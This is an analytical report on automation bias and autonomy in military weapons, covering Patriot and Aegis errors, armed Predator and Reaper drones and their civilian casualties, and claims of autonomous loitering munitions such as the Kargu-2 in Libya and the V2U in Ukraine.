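Automation bias is psychologists' term for relying too much on a machine's advice. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, divide it into errors of omission, when people fail to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, when they follow a wrong instruction from it. They treat Patriot as an example of commission and Aegis in 1988 as an example of the opposite problem, a bias against the automation. They attribute the difference to the two services' training and procedures.

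The Army's own researchers found the same problem. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* describes an inquiry begun in 2004 for Major General Michael Vane, then the chief of air defence artillery, who worried about crews' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". A poorly trained crew is still formally in the loop, but Breaking Defense quotes John Hawley, an Army psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot, as writing that an automated system in such a crew's hands is in practice fully automated.

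Operators can come to defer to a machine out of habit, without deciding to. *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion article in Military Times, describes a medical machine that halted so often, with such obscure messages, that its operators got used to pressing a key to continue. One operator kept restarting it and unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses. Trust may also carry over from one machine to another. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who had first used a more capable automated system brought a baseline of trust to other, possibly less capable ones.

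The Tornado shootdown is weaker evidence for automation bias than it first appears. The bias is clearest when people follow a machine despite signs that it is wrong, and this crew had hardly any such signs. The computer showed a missile, the IFF query went unanswered, and the equipment that might have contradicted both was in transit. More vigilance might have given them a reason to wait, but little new information. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) therefore puts much of the blame for such accidents on procurement. Ding argues that developers "set end-users up to fail" when they hear from operators only during final testing, because they then learn about confusing displays too late to change the basic design.

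### The case for automatic defences

Defenders of these systems can point to the missiles the systems stopped. The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot succeeded in eight of its nine engagements with ballistic missiles in 2003 and probably succeeded in the ninth, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Failing to fire also kills people. In 1991 a software fault kept a Patriot battery from intercepting an Iraqi Scud, which hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers.

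Automatic defences also have a narrower job than most weapons. They guard a ship or a base, usually for a limited time, against fast objects with nobody aboard. A computer is far better at measuring speed and course than at identifying civilians. American policy on autonomous weapons therefore exempts supervised defences of this kind from its special review by senior officials. People also misidentify targets without such machines. The Board recorded that an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy one.

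This is a strong argument for letting Phalanx fire at a missile five seconds away. It is weaker for longer-range systems in skies full of friendly or civilian aircraft, where a weapon meant to target "objects rather than people" can still hit a plane with people aboard. In the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all when the coalition controlled the sky. He said that if the system could not tell a plane from a missile, it needed much more restrictive rules of engagement.

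### Changes after the shootings

After flight 655 was shot down, Fogarty recommended an option to show height on Aegis's large screens and a way to make the IFF query follow the selected aircraft automatically. He also proposed more study of combat stress, and practice missile shoots in which some of the drones would fly like airliners. He wanted civil flights to climb to at least 25,000 feet before crossing the Gulf, but recommended no change to the rules of engagement. Nobody was disciplined. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced psychological testing for operators and changes to the displays.

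The reviews of 2003 recommended more human control over Patriot. The Defense Science Board wanted new software, displays and training to give operators more oversight of major actions. It also wanted repairs to the encrypted IFF and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The British recommended an IFF check with a ground authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. In 2004 the Ministry of Defence said it was carrying out its own board's recommendations. The Americans planned to replace Patriot with a better-connected system by about 2015, but Patriot remains the US Army's main air and missile defence.

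Warships still need better ways to identify aircraft. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, in what US Central Command called an apparent case of friendly fire. Both aviators ejected safely, according to Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

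## The armed Predator and Reaper

The crew of a Predator, an American drone that can stay in the air for most of a day, may watch a house for hours before deciding whether to fire, while a Patriot crew may have a minute. The Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper, are remotely piloted. People identify the target, choose it and fire, often from another continent. In most of the best-documented mistakes, they misidentified the people on the screen.

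### From spy plane to weapon

The United States had tried arming drones before the Predator. The Navy's DASH drone helicopter carried torpedoes and nuclear depth bombs but never used them in combat. In December 1971 the Air Force launched a Maverick missile from a modified Firebee target drone, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Hellfire Meets Predator*. The Air Force's interest faded when American involvement in Vietnam ended.

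The Predator first flew in 1994 as a reconnaissance aircraft. It weighed less than a small car and cruised at about 150 km/h, and its value lay in its video camera. During the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO kept most of its aircraft above 15,000 feet to avoid Serbian missiles. The Predator could look for targets from below the clouds, but the pilots overhead could not see its video. Whittle (2011), in *Predator's Big Safari*, describes controllers in Italy trying to guide the pilots to a target by radio, with little success. The Air Force therefore gave the drone a laser designator, which marks a target with a beam that another aircraft's weapon can follow. General John Jumper, who led Air Combat Command, then wanted the drone to carry its own weapon.

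The search for the al-Qaeda leader Osama bin Laden made arming the Predator more urgent. In September 2000 an unarmed Predator twice filmed a man in Afghanistan whom analysts took for bin Laden. Submarines were supposed to attack with cruise missiles, but none was in position at the second sighting. An armed drone could fire as soon as somebody gave permission.

The Air Force chose the Hellfire, a laser-guided anti-tank missile that weighed about 45 kg and was already used on Army helicopters. Engineers had to strengthen the Predator's wings and loosen the spring that held the missile on its rail, because the launch might otherwise have torn a wing off.

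The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 then held them up. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched cruise missiles with ranges of roughly 500 to 5,500 km. It defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that relies on wings for lift during most of its flight and delivers a weapon, and an armed Predator arguably fits that description. The engineers could not attach a missile to a complete aircraft until Pentagon officials ruled on this, so they took the wings off, propped them on sawhorses and ran wires to the fuselage to test the electronics. The project then stood idle for more than nine weeks, until the officials decided in December 2000 that the armed Predator was not a cruise missile.

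The weapon itself received much less legal review. The roboticist Noel Sharkey reports in *Killing Made Easy* that military lawyers saw no need to review the Predator armed with Hellfire missiles because they had already approved the aircraft and the missile separately. Sharkey worries that an army could likewise combine an approved autonomous robot with an approved weapon without a new review.

The Predator first launched a missile in flight on 16 February 2001, without a live warhead, and launched a live one on 21 February. Flight International reported that all the missiles hit their targets, stationary tanks, from 2,000 feet. By the end of May the team had fired from 15,000 feet, the Predator's normal height.

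Killing a person with a Hellfire missile was harder than hitting a tank. The CIA paid for a mud-brick building modelled on bin Laden's house, and the team put plywood figures inside. The missile went through the wall and into the ground before exploding, so anyone not very near the explosion would probably have survived. The team asked the Army about a version that would scatter fragments over a wider area. Such a warhead is more likely to kill the intended person, but it endangers people nearby.

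### The first strike and the Reaper

On 7 October 2001, the first night of the war in Afghanistan, a Predator crew followed the Taliban leader Mullah Omar from his home in Kandahar to a compound in the countryside. The crew were an Air Force captain and sergeant working 7,000 miles away at the CIA's campus in Virginia, according to *How We Missed Mullah Omar* (Whittle, 2014). Their missile destroyed a vehicle and killed at least two men, presumably bodyguards. Omar escaped. He died of natural causes in 2013.

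In Whittle's account, General Tommy Franks, the regional commander, ordered the shot. The Intercept (2015) reports that nobody is sure who did, because orders from the CIA, the Air Force, Central Command and the White House conflicted. *The Story of America's Very First Drone Strike* reports that the general in charge of air strikes was angry enough to consider calling off the opening campaign unless he got control of the CIA's drone. The weapon had a human in the loop, but the people involved disagreed about who had the authority to approve the shot.

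Predators also continued to find targets for other aircraft. One helped a Marine jet kill Mohammed Atef, al-Qaeda's military chief, according to Stars and Stripes' *As Afghanistan war nears end details emerge on how Predator drone revolutionized* (2021).

The Reaper reached Afghanistan in October 2007. The Predator carried two Hellfire missiles, while Sharkey gives the Reaper's maximum load as fourteen, or a mixture of missiles and bombs. The Air Force Test Center's *MQ-9 Reaper Successfully Destroyed a Remotely Controlled Target Using Hellfire Missile* describes the Reaper as capable of "remotely controlled or autonomous flight operations". This description covers only flight, and an aircraft can follow a route by itself without choosing anything to attack.

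### One strike, step by step

Imagine that intelligence officers believe a militant commander is staying in a farmhouse, and that a Reaper is on its way to watch it.

A team at an airfield in the region handles the take-off by direct radio link, then hands the aircraft over to a two-person crew in the United States. Air & Space Forces Magazine calls this arrangement "remote split operations". The pilot flies the aircraft and fires its weapons, and the sensor operator works the cameras and the laser. Once the Reaper is circling the farm, an autopilot can hold the circle while the crew concentrates on the video.

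The crew sees everything slightly late because the link runs through a satellite about 36,000 km above the Earth. Shay (2010), in *Pandora's Box*, calculates that the picture takes about a quarter of a second to arrive and a command takes as long to reach the aircraft. These figures include little more than the signal's travel time, so the real delay is longer. Even in half a second, a truck moving at 60 km/h travels about 8 metres. The delay hardly matters while the aircraft is circling in open sky, but it makes landing difficult, so the local team takes over again at the end. Jamming can break the link altogether, which gives designers a reason to automate the operator's job.

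Next, people have to identify who is in the house. The video may show a man arriving with two guards, but his name has to come from an informant, an intercepted call or some other intelligence. A commander then judges, usually with a military lawyer's advice, whether the man is a lawful target and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. One organisation may find the target and another may approve the attack. Woods (2012) reports that in the first American drone killing away from a conventional battlefield, in Yemen on 3 November 2002, the CIA found the target with its own Predator, but the military gave the final go-ahead.

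Once approval comes, the sensor operator puts the laser on the target and the pilot fires. The missile detects laser light reflected from the target and steers towards it. In the first air test in 2001, the missile's flight took about 17 seconds, according to Jalopnik's *The Q-1 Predator Became A History-Changing Deadly Missile Slinger*. Someone walking at an ordinary pace covers more than 20 metres in that time, enough to come round the corner of the farmhouse. If the crew notices them early enough, the sensor operator can move the laser to empty ground and the missile will follow, but in the last seconds there is no time to do this. Afterwards the Reaper can stay and film what the missile hit.

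| Task | People's part | The machine's part |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Setting the route and aiming the laser | Holding the aircraft's course and guiding the missile to the laser spot |
| Finding | Working out who and what is in the picture | Supplying the picture |
| Choosing | The whole decision | None |
| Firing | Giving the command | Releasing the missile |

The Reaper used in this way is not an autonomous weapon system under the American definition. It also could not obey Asimov's first law, because the people in charge send it to kill. Its safety constraints lie mainly in the approval process, and their effectiveness is limited by the quality of the information that reaches the person approving the strike.

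### Counting the dead

In July 2016 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies, published the American government's first overall figures. Its *Summary of U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016) covers almost seven years of the Obama presidency. The same day, Micah Zenko (2016) published a count in *Questioning Obama's Drone Deaths Data*, based on figures from three monitoring groups and using the average wherever a group gave a range.

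| | ODNI | Zenko |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2009 to December 2015 | Bush and Obama presidencies, to July 2016 |
| Strikes | 473 | about 578 |
| Combatants or militants killed | 2,372–2,581 | 4,189 |
| Civilians or other non-combatants killed | 64–116 | 474 |

Much of the difference in strikes arises because Zenko's count includes 50 under Bush and runs six months further into 2016. Non-combatants were between 2 and 5 per cent of the dead in the official count, while civilians were about 10 per cent in Zenko's. Official and independent figures for civilian deaths differ even over the same period. ODNI acknowledged that independent estimates for the period it covered ranged from more than 200 non-combatant deaths to slightly more than 900.

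Independent groups rely on press reports and sometimes on research at the site of a strike, according to the official text quoted in emptywheel's *Happy Flag-Waving Drone Document Dump* (2016). The government also has secret intelligence. The government argued, in a passage quoted in *US Drone Strikes Have Killed as Many as 116 Civilians* (2016), that it may therefore know that a person whom outside groups recorded as a civilian was a combatant.

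Each method has a weakness. Suppose a missile kills a militant commander and the man driving the car. Neighbours tell a reporter that the man was a taxi driver, so a monitoring group counts him as a civilian. An intelligence agency has a recording in which he seems to arrange a weapons delivery, so it counts two combatants. The agency may well be right, and the neighbours may have reasons to lie. But if the agency has misunderstood the recording, the same error that made the driver look like a target before the strike will keep him out of its civilian count afterwards.

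Outsiders can't settle such cases from the official figures, which don't give a death toll for the Predator and Reaper. Long War Journal's *US government releases data on 'counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities'* (2016) points out that the figures combine drone strikes with attacks by crewed aircraft and special-forces raids, and that they name no countries. They also leave out Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, where the United States was openly at war. ODNI's *Summary of 2016 Information Regarding United States Counterterrorism Strikes* (2017) added 53 strikes with the same exclusions.

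### Accurate strikes on the wrong people

The Predator had many mechanical faults. The first one to carry a laser designator, in 1999, collapsed onto its nose when it landed. Faults in a missile or its guidance can also kill bystanders by making the missile miss, but in the worst known errors the missile hit what the crew had aimed at.

Sharkey cites a case, first reported by the journalist Seymour Hersh, in which CIA operators in Afghanistan mistook a man for bin Laden and killed three people with a Hellfire missile. Later reports identified the dead as local men collecting scrap metal. On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Kabul, a drone strike on a car killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The victims had no links to the Islamic State group. The US government at first defended the strike but withdrew its claims after a New York Times investigation, and the Pentagon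 called the attack "a tragic mistake", as MIT Technology Review's *After 20 years of drone strikes, it's time to admit they've failed* (2021) recounts.

These people died mostly because the crews and commanders had a false belief about the target. The equipment worked as directed, so a more accurate missile would have killed the same people. A better camera might have helped a little, since video from several kilometres up shows what people are doing far more clearly than who they are.

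Faulty policies can lead to wrongful killings even when the intelligence is correct. Governments decide what evidence they need before killing somebody, whom they regard as a combatant and how much they will explain afterwards. In 2009 Philip Alston, the United Nations' investigator of unlawful killings, asked the United States for its legal justification for CIA strikes, and it declined because the operations were covert. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2010 that American targeting complied with all applicable law, but nobody outside the government could check this without the evidence for individual strikes. In a report later that year, Alston argued that states which disclose nothing give themselves a licence to kill.

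### Does distance make killing easier?

Sharkey argues that distance removes two obstacles to killing, the fear of being killed and the reluctance to kill. The evidence for this reluctance is shaky. It includes a claim by the US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall that only 15 to 20 per cent of American riflemen in the Second World War fired their weapons, and Sharkey concedes that critics have sharply attacked Marshall's methods. Drone crews don't seem to find killing effortless, and some accounts describe a new kind of stress among people who spend the day at war and then go home.

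The political version of the argument seems stronger to me than the psychological one.

 

Sharkey writes that voters have less reason to oppose a war if no soldiers come home in coffins. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that many officials in the Clinton and Bush administrations were uneasy about armed drones because they were such a low-risk, low-cost way to kill. Zenko counted 50 strikes away from battlefields under Bush and 528 under Obama. The increase fits Sharkey's argument but does not prove it, because the United States also had many more drones by then, and nobody knows how often it would have sent cruise missiles or commandos without them, or not attacked.

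Defenders of drones reply that distance also lets a crew be careful. Captain Rogers of the Vincennes had under four minutes to decide whether to fire, during a gun battle. The pilots over Kosovo flew high for their own safety and therefore saw less. A Reaper crew is in no danger, so it can wait for children to leave a courtyard or call off the strike.

The Kabul strike shows the limits of this reply. American drones had followed the car for about eight hours, but this did not prevent the mistake. The Air Force's inspector general later blamed confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes.

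Both sides can be right, because drones can kill fewer civilians per strike while governments carry out more strikes. If drones halve the civilian deaths per strike but the number of strikes triples, total civilian deaths rise by half.

### SWORDS, the robot behind the sandbags

Commanders were much less willing to accept an armed robot on the ground. In 2007 the US Army sent three SWORDS robots to Iraq. Each was a small tracked vehicle, adapted from a bomb-disposal robot, with a light machine gun that a soldier aimed and fired by remote control.

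The makers of SWORDS had added several safety constraints. *Special Weapons Observation Remote reconnaissance Direct action System (SWORDS)* (Dean and Zecca, 2006) lists a block on firing while the robot was moving, a fixed sequence for arming and firing the gun, and a kill switch that worked beyond the robot's normal range. The Army nevertheless reported that SWORDS had not fired its gun in combat, and people involved gave conflicting reasons.

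Kevin Fahey, who ran the Army's ground combat programmes, said that the turret had moved without a command. It had never fired by itself, but Stew Magnuson's *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* quotes him as saying that "everybody lost confidence in it". The manufacturer, Foster-Miller, called the story "an urban legend". Its spokeswoman told Danger Room, in *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded* (2008), that the robot had made three uncommanded movements, all before its safety certification in 2006. A loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint another. In the third, the motor overheated on a steep slope and shut down, and the robot slid backwards. The company had since doubled the wiring and the solder.

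The Army had approved 80 more robots, but a spokesman blamed limited funding for the delay, according to *Rifle Robots Rigged and Ready* (2007). Sharkey repeats a soldiers' joke that SWORDS was a "Taliban Re-supply Vehicle", because fighters could tip it over and take the gun. Kent (2012), in *"Taliban Resupply Vehicle" To "Terminator"*, says no enemy ever captured an armed American robot.

Popular Mechanics had reported that the Army pulled the robots out of Iraq, but Fahey denied this. The robots stayed in fixed positions behind sandbags. Robert Quinn, a Foster-Miller executive, said that senior Army leaders were uncomfortable about safety. He asked why anyone would not "just put it on a tripod" if the robot could not move. Quinn also saw a vicious circle in which the Army had not worked out how to use armed robots and could not do so without enough of them to train with.

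The accounts disagree about what moved and when, but most are compatible with the explanation that officers who had heard about the faults did not want a robot carrying a machine gun among their own soldiers, even though the faults may well have been fixed by 2007. A Predator that malfunctioned over Afghanistan was much less likely to hurt an American.

Soldiers in Iraq did not oppose armed robots in general. Sharkey describes one unit that strapped Claymore mines to MARCbots, cheap robots for looking under cars, and used them to kill insurgents hiding in alleys. Nobody had authorised this, but the troops controlled the robots themselves and were somewhat safer for using them. Fahey feared that one bad accident with SWORDS could keep armed ground robots out of service for 10 to 20 years. No such accident happened, but almost a decade later Magnuson, in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground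 robots*, found no armed ground robots in the American inventory.

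## Loitering munitions and drones that find their own targets

The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, an explosive drone that circles an area until it detects a target and then dives on it. It searches for air-defence radar transmissions and attacks without a further order. People choose every target for a Reaper, but those who launch a Harpy may never see what it hits. IAI calls the Harpy a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" in the sales brochure *HARPY NG* (2025).

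### A weapon that waits for a radar

Air-defence crews often switch a radar on only briefly, so that an anti-radiation missile arriving while the radar is off has no signal to follow. The Harpy can wait up to nine hours for the radar to come back on, according to an article from The Verge in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case in the International Committee of the Red Cross's (ICRC) online casebook. The encyclopedia entry *IAI Harpy* dates the first test to 1989 and lists South Korea, India and China among the buyers.

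People decide where and when to launch a Harpy and what kind of signal it should look for. IAI advertises that crews can launch it "without prior intelligence on the target's location", so they don't have to know where a radar is, or whether there is one. The Harpy finds, chooses and attacks the target itself. If two suitable radars start transmitting, no person decides which one it attacks. This makes the Harpy an autonomous weapon system under the American definition.

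A newer model, the Mini Harpy, also has a camera, so it can attack targets that don't transmit. When the company announced it, Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* described the camera guidance as "man-in-the-loop". IAI's current brochure, *MINI HARPY* (2025), advertises "automatic search and engagement" of fixed and moving targets "of all types". A brochure is poor evidence of how well a weapon works, and buyers may still be able to keep a person in control, but the company evidently expects customers to want the automatic mode.

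### Why a radar is easier to define than a person

An air force can define a radar target for its drone by listing the frequencies on which a particular air-defence set transmits and the timing of its pulses. A receiver can measure both, and hardly any civilian owns a device that matches. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, told The Verge that a child walking down the street won't have a high-powered radar in a backpack. He feared that software that recognises people by sight might mistake the child for a soldier.

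Whether someone is a lawful target depends largely on what they are doing and which side they belong to, and a camera can't measure either directly. If the air force described an enemy fighter as an adult with a rifle, the description would also fit a police officer or a farmer guarding sheep. A description based on uniforms would include army medics, whom the law protects.

The ICRC calls such a description a "target profile", a generalised approximation of a type of target. In a 2021 statement to the treaty talks in Geneva, reprinted by Rešlová, the ICRC said that armies mostly used autonomous weapons against certain military objects, for limited periods and in places without civilians. It wanted states to forbid using these weapons against people.

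Even a precise profile covers only part of what the law requires. A radar truck parked beside a school emits the same signal as one in an empty field. The Harpy's receiver can't detect the school, so the people who launch the Harpy must judge proportionality themselves. If they don't know where the radar is, they can judge only the area as a whole. That may be good enough for a desert, but it is much harder to defend for a city.

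### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2020, Libya's Government of National Accord began an offensive near Tripoli against the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. Turkey supplied the government with weapons, including the Kargu-2, a small explosive quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM.

A year later the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, reported that Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by piloted combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". It said the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

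Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* reported that a drone might, for the first time, have killed people without a human being consulted first. *Response to report of killer robots in Libya*, from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, omitted the "may" and said the Panel had revealed that autonomous weapons "have been used".

The Panel's wording supports less than that. Because of the "or", a piloted drone could have carried out any particular attack. A weapon programmed to work without a radio link can also work with one, and the Panel doesn't say which way the Kargu-2 was used. It also doesn't attribute any deaths to the drone. The phrase "significant casualties" in the next paragraph refers to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems. In otherwise careful coverage, The Verge misread it as referring to Haftar's forces.

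The drone's presence in Libya is much better established. Live Science mentions the remains of one, and the Panel listed the Kargu-2 among Turkey's violations of the embargo. Its capabilities are less clear. STM had a commercial reason to promote the drone, and had advertised machine learning that let it respond to targets such as a "vehicle, person etc." After the UN report, the company had a political reason to deny that the drone could strike autonomously, and Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported that it did so.

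Experts who read the same passage disagreed. Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" autonomous use. Jack McDonald, who lectures on war at King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 could be used that way but said "we don't necessarily know if it was". McDonald also noted that long-range missiles and howitzers were used in the fighting, which makes it harder to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

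Better photographs of the attacks might not have shown whether the drone was operating autonomously. "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually," Kallenborn said. An investigator would need the drone's settings or the operator's account.

The Panel also listed a Harpy among the weapons that reached the government's side. The Harpy's ability to choose targets isn't in dispute, but the Kargu-2 got more press coverage, probably because its maker had said that its targets included people.

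### How jamming and short-staffed crews favour autonomy

Drones fly roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (July 2026). Many are small first-person-view (FPV) drones. A pilot steers the drone into the target using video from its camera, so there is a human in the loop.

Hitting a target with one FPV drone takes three to six people, according to CSIS. They include the pilot, someone who watches the sensor feeds and radio conditions, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month and has fewer soldiers than Russia.

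The pilot also needs a working radio link. A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies the drone uses, so that the drone's receiver can't pick out the pilot's commands. The pilot's signal weakens as the drone flies away, while the noise from a jammer near the target grows stronger, so the link may fail just before the drone arrives. Hills can also block the signal to a drone flying low.

Onboard image recognition can take over from the pilot for the last part of the flight. For example, a pilot sees an army truck and marks it on the screen. The software stores the truck's appearance, looks for the same shape in each new picture and steers to keep it in the centre. If the drone is flying at 100 km/h and loses its link to the pilot 400 metres from the truck, it flies the last 14 seconds by itself.

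A person selected the truck, so this is a semi-autonomous weapon, much like a fire-and-forget missile. But the pilot can no longer call off the attack, even if a child climbs down from the cab during those 14 seconds.

Longer-range drones navigate by a related method. In CNN's *Ukraine's AI-enabled drones are trying to disrupt Russia's energy industry* (2024), the analyst Noah Sylvia explains that developers train a model to recognise the terrain and the target, which resembles the picture-matching in a Tomahawk. Ukraine has also said that when some of its drones lost their signal, AI guided them to Russian aircraft, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*.

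None of this requires a machine to choose a target. But if the link fails before the pilot has found one, the tracking software has no target to follow. In the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), the head of a Ukrainian drone company complains that Russia placed its jammers along the front line, which made it hard to stay in contact with drones from the moment of launch. A drone that loses contact that early is useless unless it can find a target by itself, so jamming gives armies a reason to automate target selection as well as steering.

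The shortage of people is a weaker reason to automate the commander's decision, at least for single drones. It would free only one person out of three to six, and that person does the job that matters most in law. The saving is larger if an army wants one crew to run dozens of drones, because the crew can attack only as fast as somebody can approve each target.

Both armies have also turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable to get around jamming, since the cable carries the pilot's commands without radio. The Institute for the Study of War found that both sides had expanded their use of these drones after having trouble with machine vision. The cable lets the pilot keep control until impact, but it doesn't reduce the number of people an attack needs.

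### What the hit rates measure

The most widely useful figures come from an earlier study, CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), based on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials. The table compares them with a less favourable report from the same year.

| What somebody reported | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|
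| 10–20 per cent of attacks succeed | Drones that depend on constant manual control | CSIS |
| 70–80 per cent of attacks succeed | Drones with autonomous navigation | CSIS |
| Software recognises targets from about 1 km, at best 2 km | Average in combat, and the best conditions | CSIS |
| Cameras cannot recognise targets at 500 metres | FPV drones, according to one Ukrainian manufacturer | Institute for the Study of War |

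The success rates are estimates from people who use or sell the equipment, and CSIS does not describe a trial in which both kinds of drone attacked the same targets. "Success" is also loosely defined, since Ukrainian forces expected the drones to strike within a "reasonable radius" and not at an exact point. CSIS summarises the gain as three to four times, though its ranges imply anywhere from 3.5 to eight.

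A large gain is still plausible. CSIS says that crews often need one or two drones per target where they used to need eight or nine, which roughly fits the percentages. If each attempt occupies four people for half an hour, one hit takes about 17 person-hours at a 12 per cent success rate and less than three at 75 per cent. Much of the saving in personnel is therefore possible while a person still chooses every target.

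The rates don't measure whether the pilot marked the right target. A drone that reaches 80 per cent of the vehicles its pilot marks will probably hit an ambulance if the pilot mistakes it for an army truck.

There is much less evidence about recognition errors. The Institute for the Study of War describes a video from January 2024 in which a Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, locked onto an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris, but one video can't establish an error rate. The manufacturer who complained about the cameras had tested machine vision for almost two years, and also said that the drones had trouble following moving targets. CSIS gives a false-alarm rate of 1.6 per cent for Zvook, a Ukrainian microphone network, but Zvook only detects aircraft and missiles and doesn't select targets to attack.

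Both figures, 500 metres and 1 km, could be right, because cameras, software and targets vary. A tank in an open field, for example, is easier to recognise than a van under trees. CSIS adds that developers have to keep retraining their models on new footage as the enemy changes its camouflage.

The American company Enabled Intelligence planned to use 500,000 hours of drone video from Ukraine to train military AI (Hale, 2026, *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*). In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. By October 2026 both armies were using AI-powered drones (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*), and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy was warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027.

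Better target recognition can also weaken the human check. *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it, and without an operator"), a Radio Svoboda report by Kuzakov and Martyshchenko on Ukraine's forces, quotes someone praising software that can put a square around a target a kilometre away even when the user can't see the target. A pilot who approves such an attack relies on the square, much as Patriot crews relied on an icon.

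As with Patriot's false alarms, the amount of harmless traffic nearby may matter more than the quality of the software. Suppose a drone recognises 95 per cent of army trucks and mistakes 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for them. On a road with 20 army trucks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, it would pick out 19 army trucks and 20 civilian vehicles. On a track near the trenches with 20 army trucks and five civilian cars, it would pick out 19 army trucks and probably no civilian cars. Limiting where the drone may search would therefore protect more people on that road than modestly improving its recognition.

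### Does the V2U choose its own targets?

CSIS's 2026 paper says that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", by which it means a drone that is given only a goal and works out its route, target and method of attack by itself. It says Russia has come closest, with a "fully autonomous" drone called the V2U. These statements are hard to reconcile with a later one, that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine".

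Part of the conflict between the claims is about definitions. Suppose a V2U flies to an area that a Russian officer has chosen, then picks out and attacks a tank there. It may fall short of "end-to-end" autonomy because it hasn't planned the whole mission, but it has selected and engaged a target, which is all the American definition requires. The paper doesn't describe any particular V2U attack as evidence for the second claim, which also supports CSIS's argument that American forces should start experimenting with autonomy now.

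Most of the public information about the V2U comes from Ukrainian military intelligence, which has published details of the drone's components. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, quotes the agency as saying the drone's key feature is an ability to "autonomously search for and select targets". The agency thinks Ukrainian jamming probably led the Russians to give up satellite navigation, according to *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI*. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine's best weapons* says the drone compares what it sees with stored images of tanks, rocket launchers, artillery and air defences.

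Ukraine has good access to the wreckage but is also one side in the war, so Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) discusses the drone's importance on the condition that "these reports are true". The Institute for the Study of War provides some further support, relaying a Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert's account of a Russian swarm drone, probably the V2U. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day in test groups of two to six, and the drones needed no operator to approve the final strike.

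Even when a drone's wreckage contains equipment for recognising vehicles, investigators can't easily tell from it whether the drone or a pilot chose the target on a particular flight. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* points out that Ukrainian intelligence itself indicates a pilot can fly the V2U like an ordinary FPV drone.

The most serious accusation appears in OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, which says that the drone has attacked groups of people, including at markets. AI generated the summary, and the OECD warns against treating the database's contents as its official view. If the attacks happened, the software may have mistaken something in the market for a military vehicle. Or somebody may have included people in its target profile, or a pilot may have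 aimed at the market deliberately. Better recognition software would help only in the first case.

Russia has probably used a drone in combat that can choose its own targets, but outsiders don't know how often the drone, rather than a pilot, has made the choice. CSIS goes further than the evidence supports when it refers to "fully autonomous systems".

Claims about Ukrainian drones raise the same difficulty. In *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищив український ШІ безпілотник*, Sizov (2026) reports on a New Scientist interview with the developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi. Kokhanovskyi said that about two years earlier, trial drones near Bakhmut had entered a set area, lost contact with their operators, and then searched for and attacked targets by themselves. Ukrainian troops later found destroyed equipment and dead Russian soldiers in the area. If the account is right, the drones were autonomous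 weapon systems and may have killed people, although other weapons could have caused some of the damage. Ukraine has not widely adopted the method.

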